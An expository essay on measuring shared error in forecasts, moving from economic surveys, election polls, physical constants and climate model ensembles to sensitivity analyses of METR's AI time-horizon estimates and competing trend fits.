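Economists often use disagreement among professional forecasters as a proxy for uncertainty about growth or inflation. In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, Lahiri and Sheng (2010) worked out what this leaves out. They split each forecaster's error into the effect of shocks that hit everyone, such as a jump in the oil price that nobody foresaw, and a part peculiar to that forecaster. This gives

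forecast uncertainty = disagreement + variance of common shocks

where disagreement is the variance across forecasters. The sum has the same form as the one Rougier and colleagues derived for climate models, with the common shocks in place of the discrepancy.

Suppose forecasts of next year's inflation differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If common shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, total uncertainty is 0.58 points, and disagreement is a reasonable proxy for it. If the economy becomes less stable and common shocks grow to 1.5 points, total uncertainty rises to 1.58 points, but the forecasters may disagree no more than before. Disagreement is therefore a poor proxy in unstable periods, and it is also worse at long horizons because more common shocks can accumulate before the outcome.

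Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey in which forecasters give probabilities as well as single figures. The probabilities show how uncertain each forecaster claims to be, which cannot be inferred from the disagreement between their central estimates. The claimed uncertainty may still be wrong, so the variance of common shocks has to be estimated from past errors.

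One recent error is a poor guide to that variance. Even if common shocks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the shock will be smaller than 0.2 points in about one year in ten. Lahiri and Sheng favour GARCH-type models, which use a long series of errors to estimate how the variance changes over time. The survey began in 1968 and had more than 150 quarterly rounds by 2010, but its probability questions about inflation and output growth concern calendar years. Several rounds therefore share each outcome, and the number of separate outcomes is closer to 40. Past errors are a fair guide while volatility changes gradually, but at the start of a crisis a GARCH model raises its estimate only after the first large errors.

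### Election polls

Elections supply many forecasts of the same quantity and a nearly exact outcome. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compares 4,221 American polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. It calculates each poll's error as the Republican share of support for the two main parties minus the Republican share of the two-party vote.

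Across all the elections, the errors centred on roughly zero, so the polls favoured neither party overall. But the errors were much larger than random sampling would produce. Individual polls could have been very noisy but unbiased, or the polls in each election could have shared a bias that favoured Republicans in some elections and Democrats in others.

Averaging the polls within each election separates these explanations, because it reduces only the noise. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased polls with twice the variance of simple random sampling and found that the real averages missed by much more than the simulated ones, especially in elections for senator and governor.

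They then estimated the two parts with a statistical model:

y_i ~ Normal(p_i, σ_i²)

logit(p_i) = logit(v_r) + α_r + β_r t_i

σ_i² = p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i + τ_r²

Poll i has n_i respondents and reports a Republican share y_i. The actual vote share in election r is v_r, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The terms α and β describe a bias that all polls in the election share and that can change steadily with the time t before the vote. The variance σ² combines sampling error with τ², the extra variance between polls that sampling doesn't explain. When applied to simulated polls with no bias, the model estimated an average bias of only 0.2 percentage points.

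The table gives the results for the real polls, with errors in percentage points. The typical error is the root mean square, and the shared bias is the average size of an election's bias, regardless of direction.

| Office | Elections | Polls | Typical error | Error expected from sampling | 95% intervals that contained the result | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 241 | 1,646 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
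| Governor | 188 | 1,079 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President, by state | 179 | 1,496 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Shared bias severely limits how much averaging polls can reduce error. If the biases follow a normal distribution around zero, an average absolute bias of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6. Individual Senate polls scatter around their biased centre with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, according to the model. A forecaster who averages ten such polls and considers only their scatter would report a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Including the shared bias raises it to 2.8, and with 100 polls it would still be more than 2.6.

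Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several causes. Polling firms have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so unexpected turnout affects nearly all of them. Within a state, polling biases for different offices were also correlated, at between 0.39 and 0.50 after the researchers removed one extreme case. A forecaster who treated each race as an independent test would therefore overestimate how much evidence they had.

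Whether an error counts as shared bias or scatter depends on how the analyst groups the polls. If one firm's polls always lean the same way, the analyst can model that lean as a bias or leave it in the variance. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post, argues that adding the firm to the model increases the typical bias of a single poll but need not change the average bias in an election. Analysts face a similar choice with benchmarks. An error common to all coding benchmarks is shared error in an ensemble of coding series, but it adds to the spread in a more varied ensemble.

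Overall, the typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins of error implied. This doesn't justify doubling every margin, because sampling error shrinks as a poll grows but the bias doesn't, so a very large poll could need much more than a doubling. Andrew Gelman, one of the researchers, agreed in the comments on *Survey Statistics* that such a general rule would be problematic.

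#### How well earlier polling errors predicted later ones

The size of the shared bias showed no consistent trend between 1998 and 2014, even though average response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012. Past elections were therefore some basis for widening the margin of error, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues recommend. They were less useful for predicting the direction of the next error, because the biases had largely cancelled out across elections.

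*Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) estimates that polling bias was much higher in the 2016 presidential election than in earlier ones, and attributes a sizeable part of the increase to the many undecided voters. The day before the election, the *New York Times* put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 85%. Donald Trump beat forecasts of the popular vote by only about two points, but the errors in different states tended to go the same way, and he carried nearly all the key swing states.

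The 179 state-level presidential contests in the earlier data came from only four election years. If national conditions shift the errors in many states together, these contests provide much less information about the next presidential election than 179 independent outcomes would. With four independent outcomes, an estimate of the size of the shared error would have a standard error of about 35%.

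Researchers also have to separate faulty polls from voters who changed their minds. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found similar average errors one month and one week before an election, which suggests that late changes in opinion accounted for little of the error. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that typical estimates of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election. They model voters' preferences as drifting from day to day and give early polls less weight when opinion is volatile.

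A later analysis covers 6,375 polls for 318 Senate elections between 1990 and 2022. One of its researchers writes in the comments on *Survey Statistics* that the errors became smaller over time but also more uniform. Polls with similar errors agree more closely, so their spread can fall faster than their error.

### Physical constants

Each measurement of a physical constant comes with a stated uncertainty that a later, more precise measurement can test, much as an outcome tests a forecast. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) applied this test to historical measurements and recommended values. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

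Henrion and Fischhoff assessed physicists' stated uncertainties with the surprise index, the share of later results that fall more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the earlier value. If the errors were normally distributed and the stated uncertainties were correct, about 2% of later results would fall that far away. They compare the physicists' record with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people judge uncertain quantities. In those experiments, 20 to 45% of true values typically fall outside ranges that should contain 98% of them, though this does not mean that physicists missed as often.

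Part of the problem is that the stated error may cover only the variation within one laboratory. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, explained that experimenters often estimated this error by repeating observations under carefully controlled conditions. When two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the stated error. Repetition had reduced the random variation but not the effects of each laboratory's equipment and procedures.

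Comparing laboratories cannot reveal a mistake they all share, such as a wrong value for a quantity they all use in their calculations. Detecting such a mistake requires a measurement by a method that doesn't depend on that value.

Even a correction based on the average past error may allow too little for large mistakes. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of stated uncertainties in physics and medicine, finds that errors from mistakes and unknown problems appear to follow power laws, which make large errors far more common than a normal distribution does. Suppose 5% of errors exceed two standard deviations, and the share exceeding a given size falls with the cube of that size. Then about one error in 300 exceeds five standard deviations, compared with fewer than one in a million under a normal distribution.

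Detecting even severe overconfidence from surprises alone takes dozens of comparisons. If the true surprise rate is 10%, five times what it should be, 20 independent comparisons will contain no surprises about one time in eight. With 50 comparisons, this happens about one time in 200.

The historical pattern also need not hold in every period. The internationally recommended values of the physical constants in 1986 came from a joint calculation that combined many measurements. Four years later, Taylor and Cohen reported in *Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (1990) that new results gave uncertainties five to seven times smaller, and that the values had moved by less than two of the 1986 standard deviations. On this evidence, the 1986 uncertainties were reasonable, and enlarging them to correct for earlier overconfidence might have made them too wide. But an error in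 one measurement could have affected several of the jointly calculated constants, so these successes were not independent.

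## Climate projection, where the outcome is decades away

A climate projection estimates how temperature, rainfall and other conditions will change if greenhouse gas emissions follow a given path, often to the end of the century. Climate scientists therefore have to judge the error their models share without the record of outcomes that weather forecasters and pollsters have. In its 2007 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, acknowledged that nobody can verify such projections and that the models share systematic errors.

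Much of this work relies on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments on their own climate models. Its fifth phase, CMIP5, included more than 40 models from over 20 centres. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that CMIP contains whatever the institutions with enough resources and interest contributed, so researchers call it an "ensemble of opportunity". Nobody chose the models to cover the range of possible models. Benchmark ensembles come about in much the same way. Various teams built the 41 benchmarks in Epoch's index for their own reasons, not as a random sample of all the work AI models might do.

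Ensembles of climate models and ensembles of AI capability forecasts are both small, and forecasters use both to predict conditions outside the range of the data. High-quality climate observations often cover 60 years or less, and greenhouse gas concentrations in 2100 may be far higher than in any of those years. AI forecasters likewise extend trends to capability levels that no AI model has reached.

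### Shared ancestry

Climate research groups share code, literature, approximations and the observations they use to evaluate their models, so two models with different names can be near-copies. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, showed that these relationships are visible in the models' output. They measured how surface temperature or precipitation varied across space and time in each model's control simulation, then applied hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar items step by step into a family tree. Models from the same institution were close together in the tree, as were successive versions of one model and models with versions of the same atmospheric component.

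*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) examined the next generation of climate models. The new models agreed better with observations than the older ones, and the worst models had disappeared. But most of the new models were based heavily on their predecessors, and some also included ideas and code from other models. A result that appears in both generations therefore doesn't count as two independent findings.

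A model's output is an imperfect guide to its ancestry because unrelated models can produce similar climates through different mechanisms. Boé (2018), as described by Abramowitz and colleagues, took a more direct approach and counted how many whole components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models shared. Sharing even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer. However, the count relied on version numbers, which research centres may not assign consistently. Kuma and colleagues (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reconstructed the ancestry of 167 models from published descriptions and found 12 main families. This suggests that the effective number of models is far below 167, though not necessarily 12, because members of a family still differ and separate families can share assumptions.

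Climate models use the same equations for the flow of air and water because physicists have good evidence for them, so this similarity is no reason to discount the models. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that independence matters only where observations leave real doubt, for instance about how to approximate small-scale processes. They also show why the distance between two models is not enough to identify a shared error. Two models with similar results may well share a mistake if both fall on the same side of the observations, but if the observations lie between them, both may simply be accurate.

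If the real climate is one more draw from the same distribution as the models, the errors of two unrelated models have a correlation of 0.5, because both errors are measured against the same real climate. An analyst who expected a correlation of zero would wrongly conclude that the models were related.

### Weighting by performance and independence

The simplest correction is to keep one model from each institution. Abramowitz and colleagues recommend this for general use, provided that researchers also remove near-copies from different institutions and keep a second model from the same institution if its approach differs significantly. In *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models*, Sansom and colleagues used a similar rule to reduce the CMIP5 ensemble to 13 models for a projection of Arctic temperature.

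Other researchers keep all the models and give each one a weight. In a scheme that Knutti and colleagues published in 2017, the weight of model i is proportional to

w_i = exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²))

D_i is the distance between model i and observations of the recent climate, for example the root mean square difference in temperature across a map. S_ij is the distance between models i and j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The numerator falls as a model's performance gets worse. The denominator is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and close to 2 for a model with one near-copy, so the two together get roughly one model's weight. The analyst chooses σ_D, which sets how quickly poor performance reduces a weight, and σ_S, which sets how similar two models must be to count as copies.

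Suppose models A and B are copies that project 4°C of warming, while an unrelated model C projects 2.5°C. The plain average is 3.5°C. If all three perform equally well, the formula gives half the weight to C and a quarter to each copy, and the average falls to 3.25°C. If A and B are σ_D away from the observations and C is half as far, C's share rises to 68% and the average falls to 3.0°C. Halving σ_D then raises C's share to 95% and lowers the average to 2.6°C, although neither the models nor the observations have changed.

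Abramowitz and colleagues report that when Herger and colleagues (2018) selected subsets of models, the best subset depended on the climate variable, the observational dataset and whether they matched averages or trends. Selecting by performance alone, without regard to dependence between models, could make the ensemble mean worse than that of randomly chosen models. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, explains that tuning an ensemble to one variable produces uncertainty estimates that are too narrow. In a study of future Australian rainfall, Herger and colleagues got better estimates by optimising for several variables separately and merging the results.

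Even ideal weights would not remove an error that all the models share. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest projections. If every model warms too slowly, the weighted average will too, whatever the weights.

### Chandler's model of the shared error

Chandler (2013), in *Exploiting strength, discounting weakness*, proposed a statistical model that weights the climate models, or simulators, and also includes an explicit term for their shared error. In the notation used earlier, with H for the historical period and F for the future, the climate of simulator i is

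X_{i,H} = T_H + δ_H + r_{i,H}

X_{i,F} = T_F + δ_F + r_{i,F}

T is the true climate, δ is the shared error, and r_i is the simulator's own deviation. In the coexchangeable model of Rougier and colleagues, every r_i has the same variance. Chandler lets the variance differ, so a simulator that the analyst expects to deviate further from the consensus gets less weight.

The analyst first estimates the simulators' consensus for both periods. Subtracting the observed historical climate from the historical consensus gives an estimate of δ_H, with some uncertainty because the observed decades also contain natural variation. To correct the projection, the analyst needs the future error δ_F, which nobody can observe. As Sansom and colleagues set out, Chandler's suggestion amounts to assuming that

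δ_F = δ_H + c, with Var(c) = κ·Var(δ_H)

The future error is the past error plus an unknown change c, and κ determines how large that change is likely to be.

Suppose the consensus is 0.5°C too cold for the historical period and projects a future temperature 3.0°C above the observed historical one. Correcting for the 0.5°C gap raises the projection to 3.5°C. Chandler suggests estimating the variance of δ_H as the square of the historical gap, here 0.5². The shared error contributes a standard deviation of 0.5°C to the projection if κ is 1, and 1.0°C if κ is 4. The analyst can't estimate κ from the data, so has to choose it by judgement.

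Estimating the variance from one gap is also unreliable, as Sansom and colleagues point out. If the consensus had been only 0.1°C too cold, the standard deviation with κ equal to 1 would be 0.1°C. But a close match to the past may be luck, or it may occur because modelling groups developed their models using the same observations. A better estimate would require an extremely long record, because the shared error probably changes slowly, so neighbouring decades provide almost the same information.

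Sansom and colleagues instead set the standard deviation of the shared error to a fixed multiple of the ensemble's spread. The multiple must be at least 1, and they cite a value of 1.2 that Rougier and colleagues suggested for surface temperature. With a spread of 0.8°C, the allowance for shared error is then 0.96°C. This method doesn't rely on a single historical gap, but the choice of multiple is still a judgement. Models that share the same mistakes will also have a small spread, and so a small allowance. Rougier and colleagues guarded against this by adding a further variance that doesn't depend on the spread, but its size is also a judgement.

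### Each model in turn as the truth

Climate scientists cannot test a weighting scheme on the real climate of 2100, so they test it on simulated climates. In a model-as-truth test, also known as a perfect model test, they remove one model from the ensemble and treat its output as the real climate. They weight or select the remaining models using only the removed model's historical period, then compare the resulting projection with the removed model's simulated 21st century. They repeat this for every model and check whether the scheme usually beats an equally weighted average.

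The test can expose a method that fits the past without improving the projection. Abramowitz and colleagues describe how Herger and colleagues selected models using temperatures from 1956 to 2013. When they matched average temperatures, the selected models also did well for 2013 to 2100. When they matched temperature trends, the improvement did not carry over to the later period.

Researchers have to remove near-copies of the "true" model before running the test. Otherwise the ensemble will usually contain one, and the scheme will succeed by finding it, which would be impossible with the real climate.

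If the models are exchangeable, each should look like a plausible member of the ensemble when it is treated as the truth. An outlier that the others consistently fail to predict is evidence against exchangeability. But, like any cross-validation within an ensemble, the test cannot detect an error common to all the models. Suppose five models project warming of 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5°C, and an analyst predicts each from the average of the other four. The root mean square error is 0.9°C. If all five omit a process that will add another 1°C, the error in the test is still 0.9°C, because the model treated as the truth omits the process too.

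Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient. They add that it tends to be too easy because shared biases make models agree more with one another than with observations.

A model-as-truth test can also support a relationship that holds only among models. Sansom and colleagues found that, in parts of the Arctic, a model's projected warming is related to its historical temperature. Combining this relationship with observed temperatures lowered the projected warming by more than 2°C in some regions and reduced the uncertainty by up to 30%. The test could confirm that the relationship predicts warming in a model left out of the fit, but applying it to the Earth needs another argument. In this case there is a physical one. Sea ice reflects sunlight, so the amount of ice a region has to lose affects how much it can warm.

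### The CMIP6 models that warm too fast

When the sixth phase of the project, CMIP6, produced its first results, some models had a much higher climate sensitivity than earlier models. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* quotes the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather as saying that about 20% of the models warmed by 5°C or more for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weighting every model equally would put the chance of such a high sensitivity at about one in five.

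In *Climate simulations*, a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues explain that CMIP6 included more sophisticated treatments of ice, water and clouds than earlier phases did. They expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but say that in the meantime improving one part can make the whole model more sensitive. More realistic parts therefore don't guarantee a better projection. The projections also weren't independent of one another. Kuma and colleagues note that runs from the same model had proliferated in CMIP6, and that models in the same family tend to have similar sensitivities.

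The IPCC's sixth assessment stopped treating the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists the other evidence it used: the climates of the distant past, observations of surface temperature and ocean heat content, and models of physical processes. On this evidence, the IPCC judged the hottest models likely to be too hot. Its published projections, which Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* calls "assessed global warming", combine model results with observational constraints.

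Unlike reweighting the models against one another, this procedure could have revealed a problem even if every CMIP6 model had been too hot, because much of the evidence came from outside the ensemble. The evidence still depended partly on climate modelling, since it included models of physical processes, and the judgement about the hot models cannot yet be checked against the climate of 2100.

The assessed ranges also cover only some of the quantities people need. Carbon Brief describes the difficulty this poses for researchers studying local impacts, daily extremes or rainfall, who still depend on the models themselves. There is also disagreement about how far to discard the hot models. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that they remain useful for studying what would happen if sensitivity were very high.

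Good evidence about global temperature may do little to constrain the error in other variables. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* finds very large differences between models in projected drought across the world's main crop-growing regions, even at 2°C of global warming. It also reports that observed trends in some important variables are at or beyond the edge of the models' range, so the ensemble may not include the worst cases.

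### What carries over to AI forecasts

Many of these methods would work with benchmark series. Forecasters could trace which benchmarks reuse the same tasks, builders or scoring methods and give near-copies less weight, though they would have to measure separately how strongly the results correlate. They could also treat each series in turn as the truth, calibrate the others on scores up to 2024, and test how well they predict its later growth. Success would show that one benchmark helps to predict another, but not that any of them predicts performance on real work.

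Climate scientists' main advantage over AI forecasters is that they have measured their target for decades. They can compare simulated and observed temperatures to estimate, at least roughly, the historical error δ_H. AI forecasters have long series of test scores but few measurements of how well AI models do real work, so they have little data for estimating even the past error.

Physics also helps climate scientists judge how the error might change. A projection has to respect the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it loses, and measurements of ocean heat help check that balance. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) describes how Jonko and colleagues (2018) fitted simple energy balance models to the output of large climate models, then used the results as prior information when fitting the same simple models to observations. Scientists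 also have evidence from the distant past, when climates were unlike today's. No comparable law connects scores on gradable tasks with performance on an engineer's job, and there is no earlier era of AI in which that connection was different.

A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty depends on κ. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons are two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's suite. Treating this as the single historical gap, with a factor of 2.5, gives a gap of 1.3 doublings. Under Chandler's link with κ equal to 1, the standard deviation of the change in the gap is also 1.3 doublings, so the range within one standard deviation runs from no gap to real-work horizons six times shorter than test horizons. With κ equal to 4, it runs from real-work horizons 2.5 times longer than test horizons to 16 times shorter. Climate scientists can use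 physics to argue for a value of κ, but AI forecasters have little to go on except opinion.

A forecaster who can't defend any particular distribution for the shared error could state limits on it instead. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) recommends this approach, called partial identification, for problems that larger samples don't solve. The method derives the range of answers compatible with the data and with assumptions that most people would accept. Suppose benchmark series show three doublings a year, and the forecaster assumes only that they overstate growth on real work by between zero and 1.5 doublings a year. True growth is then between 1.5 and 3 doublings a year, or an 8- to 64-fold increase in two years. The range is wide and assigns no probabilities to the values inside it, but a critic can see that its width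 comes entirely from the assumed limits on the shared error and can propose different ones.

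## One benchmark series analysed in several ways

A forecaster can analyse the same data in several ways to find some structural errors before the outcomes are known. If two reasonable analyses of the same results differ, sampling error cannot explain the difference. METR publishes the code and data behind its time horizons, so its staff and outside researchers have been able to refit them.

Analysts can reasonably differ in how they turn an AI model's results into a time horizon and how they fit a trend to the horizons. They can also disagree about which runs to count as successes.

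### The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its estimates depend on the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

The note focuses on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. This estimate is the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, and it is unusually sensitive to the shape METR assumes for the curve because the model was close to the limit of the task suite. None of the roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more, even after METR expanded the suite in January.

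METR assumes that the probability of success follows a logistic curve, which gets very close to 100% for short tasks. If an AI model fails a task it had a 99.9% chance of completing according to the curve, the curve fits the data much worse, and the fitting procedure makes it shallower to reduce the error. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated the effect by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made Opus 4.6's record strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

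METR tried eleven alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, a rolling average of success rates, and a logistic curve with one slope for all AI models. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on families of similar tasks left out of the fit. The logistic curve with one slope predicted them best, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours.

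Another check removed the 34 publicly available tasks, which AI models might have seen in training. This changed most 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from RE-Bench. On one of its problems, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems of this kind. METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

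Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When no human time is available, researchers estimate the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, so an AI model that solves them appears more capable than it is.

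METR estimated the size of this effect using SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added more random noise to the task lengths, measured how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised Opus 4.6's horizon by more than half on average, so removing the existing noise would lower it by about 36%. But the simulations ranged from no effect to a 150% increase, and METR cannot rule out any true reduction between zero and 60%.

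The table shows how the main changes affect the result for Opus 4.6. Every row except the second uses METR's usual logistic curve. METR reports the effect of the cap on task lengths as a range for recent AI models.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 12.0 hours | – |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8.4 hours | −30% |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10.2 to 10.8 hours | −10 to −15% |
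| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | −40% |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours | −36% |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 hours | −55% |

The effects of these changes overlap: the common-slope method is already less sensitive to noise, so correcting for noise lowers its estimate by only 6%. After the correction, four curves give estimates between 6.8 and 7.9 hours on the full suite. This agreement is only modest support for the result, since all four use the same estimate of how noisy the task lengths are.

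### Changes that mostly lower the estimate

Every figure in the table lies inside METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. METR points out that reasonable analysis choices generally produce estimates within its intervals. This is somewhat reassuring for a reader who wants only a rough range, but it doesn't show that the method is unbiased.

METR calculates the interval by drawing new samples from its own task families, tasks and attempts, then fitting the same kind of curve to each sample. If the method produces curves that are too shallow, it will do so in nearly every sample, and the whole interval will be too high. The interval is also so wide that it could contain a large bias, since it would still include the true value if the estimate were twice that value.

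The direction of the changes is more informative. If METR's choices were typical of reasonable ones, the alternatives should raise the estimate about as often as they lower it. Most of the alternatives in the March note lower the 50% horizons of recent models, which suggests the published figures are more likely too high than too low.

This evidence is weaker than a simple count implies, because several of the changes work through the same mechanism, a shallow curve near the limit of the suite, and so are not independent. The list also leaves out choices that would have the opposite effect. In an earlier note on the limitations of its work, METR says that using the arithmetic mean of human times instead of the geometric mean would make tasks about 25% longer on average. METR also ignores failed human attempts, although some of those failures suggest that a task takes longer than its recorded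 time.

A bias matters most to a trend forecast when it affects some AI models more than others. Making every task 25% longer would raise every horizon by 25% and leave the growth rate unchanged. Noise in the task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers only the latest points and flattens the trend.

A rough calculation from two models shows the size of the effect. Lee gives a time horizon of 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, and Opus 4.6 followed 14 months later. If Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time is 3.4 months. It rises to 4.0 months after the noise correction and to 4.7 months if METR also drops the public tasks, assuming that o1's estimate stays the same. The first trend, extended from Opus 4.6, reaches a one-month horizon (167 working hours) after about 13 months, and the last reaches it after about 23.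 The two forecasts therefore differ by about ten months, although both analyses stay inside the confidence interval.

### Human time, difficulty and slope

The alternatives in the March note mostly change the curve for each AI model separately. Fithian instead estimates one flexible relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, shared by 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

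GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 4 minutes, so most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 happened in a range where a small gain in capability lengthens the horizon a lot. Fithian's estimates also predict held-out results better than the simpler logistic curve does. They aren't evidence against the exponential trend itself, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

The treatment of slopes can also change an estimate of growth on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates the success rates of AI agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

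An analyst could place the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and fit a separate logistic curve to each month. The 50% time horizon then grows 2.6-fold, from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, but the 80% horizon grows only 1.3-fold, from 13 to 16 minutes. If the analyst requires the same slope in both months, both horizons grow about fourfold.

Naam bases his claim of slow growth at OpenAI on the 80% horizon, the more sensitive figure in this example. An 80% horizon of about 15 minutes is far below the two-hour minimum in these figures, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a much better estimate.

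### Four trend shapes with nearly the same fit

The shape of the trend over time matters even more for long-range forecasts. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data through GPT-5.2 (December 2025) jointly estimated each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It compared four ways ability might grow. One corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, two correspond to faster-than-exponential growth (a quadratic and a power law), and one corresponds to growth that eventually levels off.

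The reanalysis compared the four shapes with a score called ELPD-LOO, the expected log pointwise predictive density with leave-one-out cross-validation. The analyst removes one result, fits the model to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the missing result. The score is the sum over all results:

ELPD-LOO = Σ log p(y_i | all results except y_i)

A higher score is better. If an AI model succeeds at a task, a statistical model that gave success a probability of 0.8 scores log 0.8, or −0.22, while one that gave it 0.5 scores −0.69.

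The four shapes differed by at most about six points in total. Over 2,000 results, for example, this would be 0.003 points per result, or a 0.3% difference in the probability each model typically gives to what happened. All four had a Brier score of 0.067. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

The near-tie is partly due to how the score works. Removing one result leaves all of that AI model's other results in the data. Because the reanalysis also lets each AI model lie above or below the trend, these remaining results largely determine its estimated ability, whatever the trend's shape. The score therefore mainly measures how well the statistical model predicts results on particular tasks. A test that removed every result for the latest AI models would depend more on the trend, though it would have only a few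 models to predict.

The four forecasts separate quickly after the data end. The levelling-off curve almost never reaches a one-month time horizon, while the other three eventually do. A much more distant threshold is an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person 125 years. An equal mixture of the two faster-than-exponential curves gives an average date of around April 2031 for this threshold, and exponential growth gives a date about 1.7 years later.

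That date is based on an average over all tasks of a given length, including unusually hard ones. The reanalysis also calculated 80% horizons for a task of average difficulty for its length, which were roughly ten times longer. Using these longer horizons brings the 2031 date forward by only about 0.9 years, because they grow at nearly the same rate.

The earlier METR note gives a more extreme example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's timelines model, one parameter controls how far growth departs from an exponential. Changing it can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and METR warns that there is little data for estimating the parameter.

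### A sigmoid and the readings that followed

METR had also considered a logistic trend, or sigmoid, and concluded that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, would be far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the record-setting models in METR's data and put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025. Their data covered 15 AI models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve is

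h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steeply and when the curve rises. Ge and colleagues describe this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast.

Ge and colleagues' sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, being wrong by a factor of two matters much more for long horizons. Predicting 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4 adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 274 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 adds almost 19,000. A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest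 models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

Their figures also limit how high the ceiling can be. With 15 models and a mean squared error of 27, the curve can be off by at most about 20 minutes for any one model, so its value at GPT-5's release is at most 157 minutes. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point, when a sigmoid has passed half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be below about 5.2 hours.

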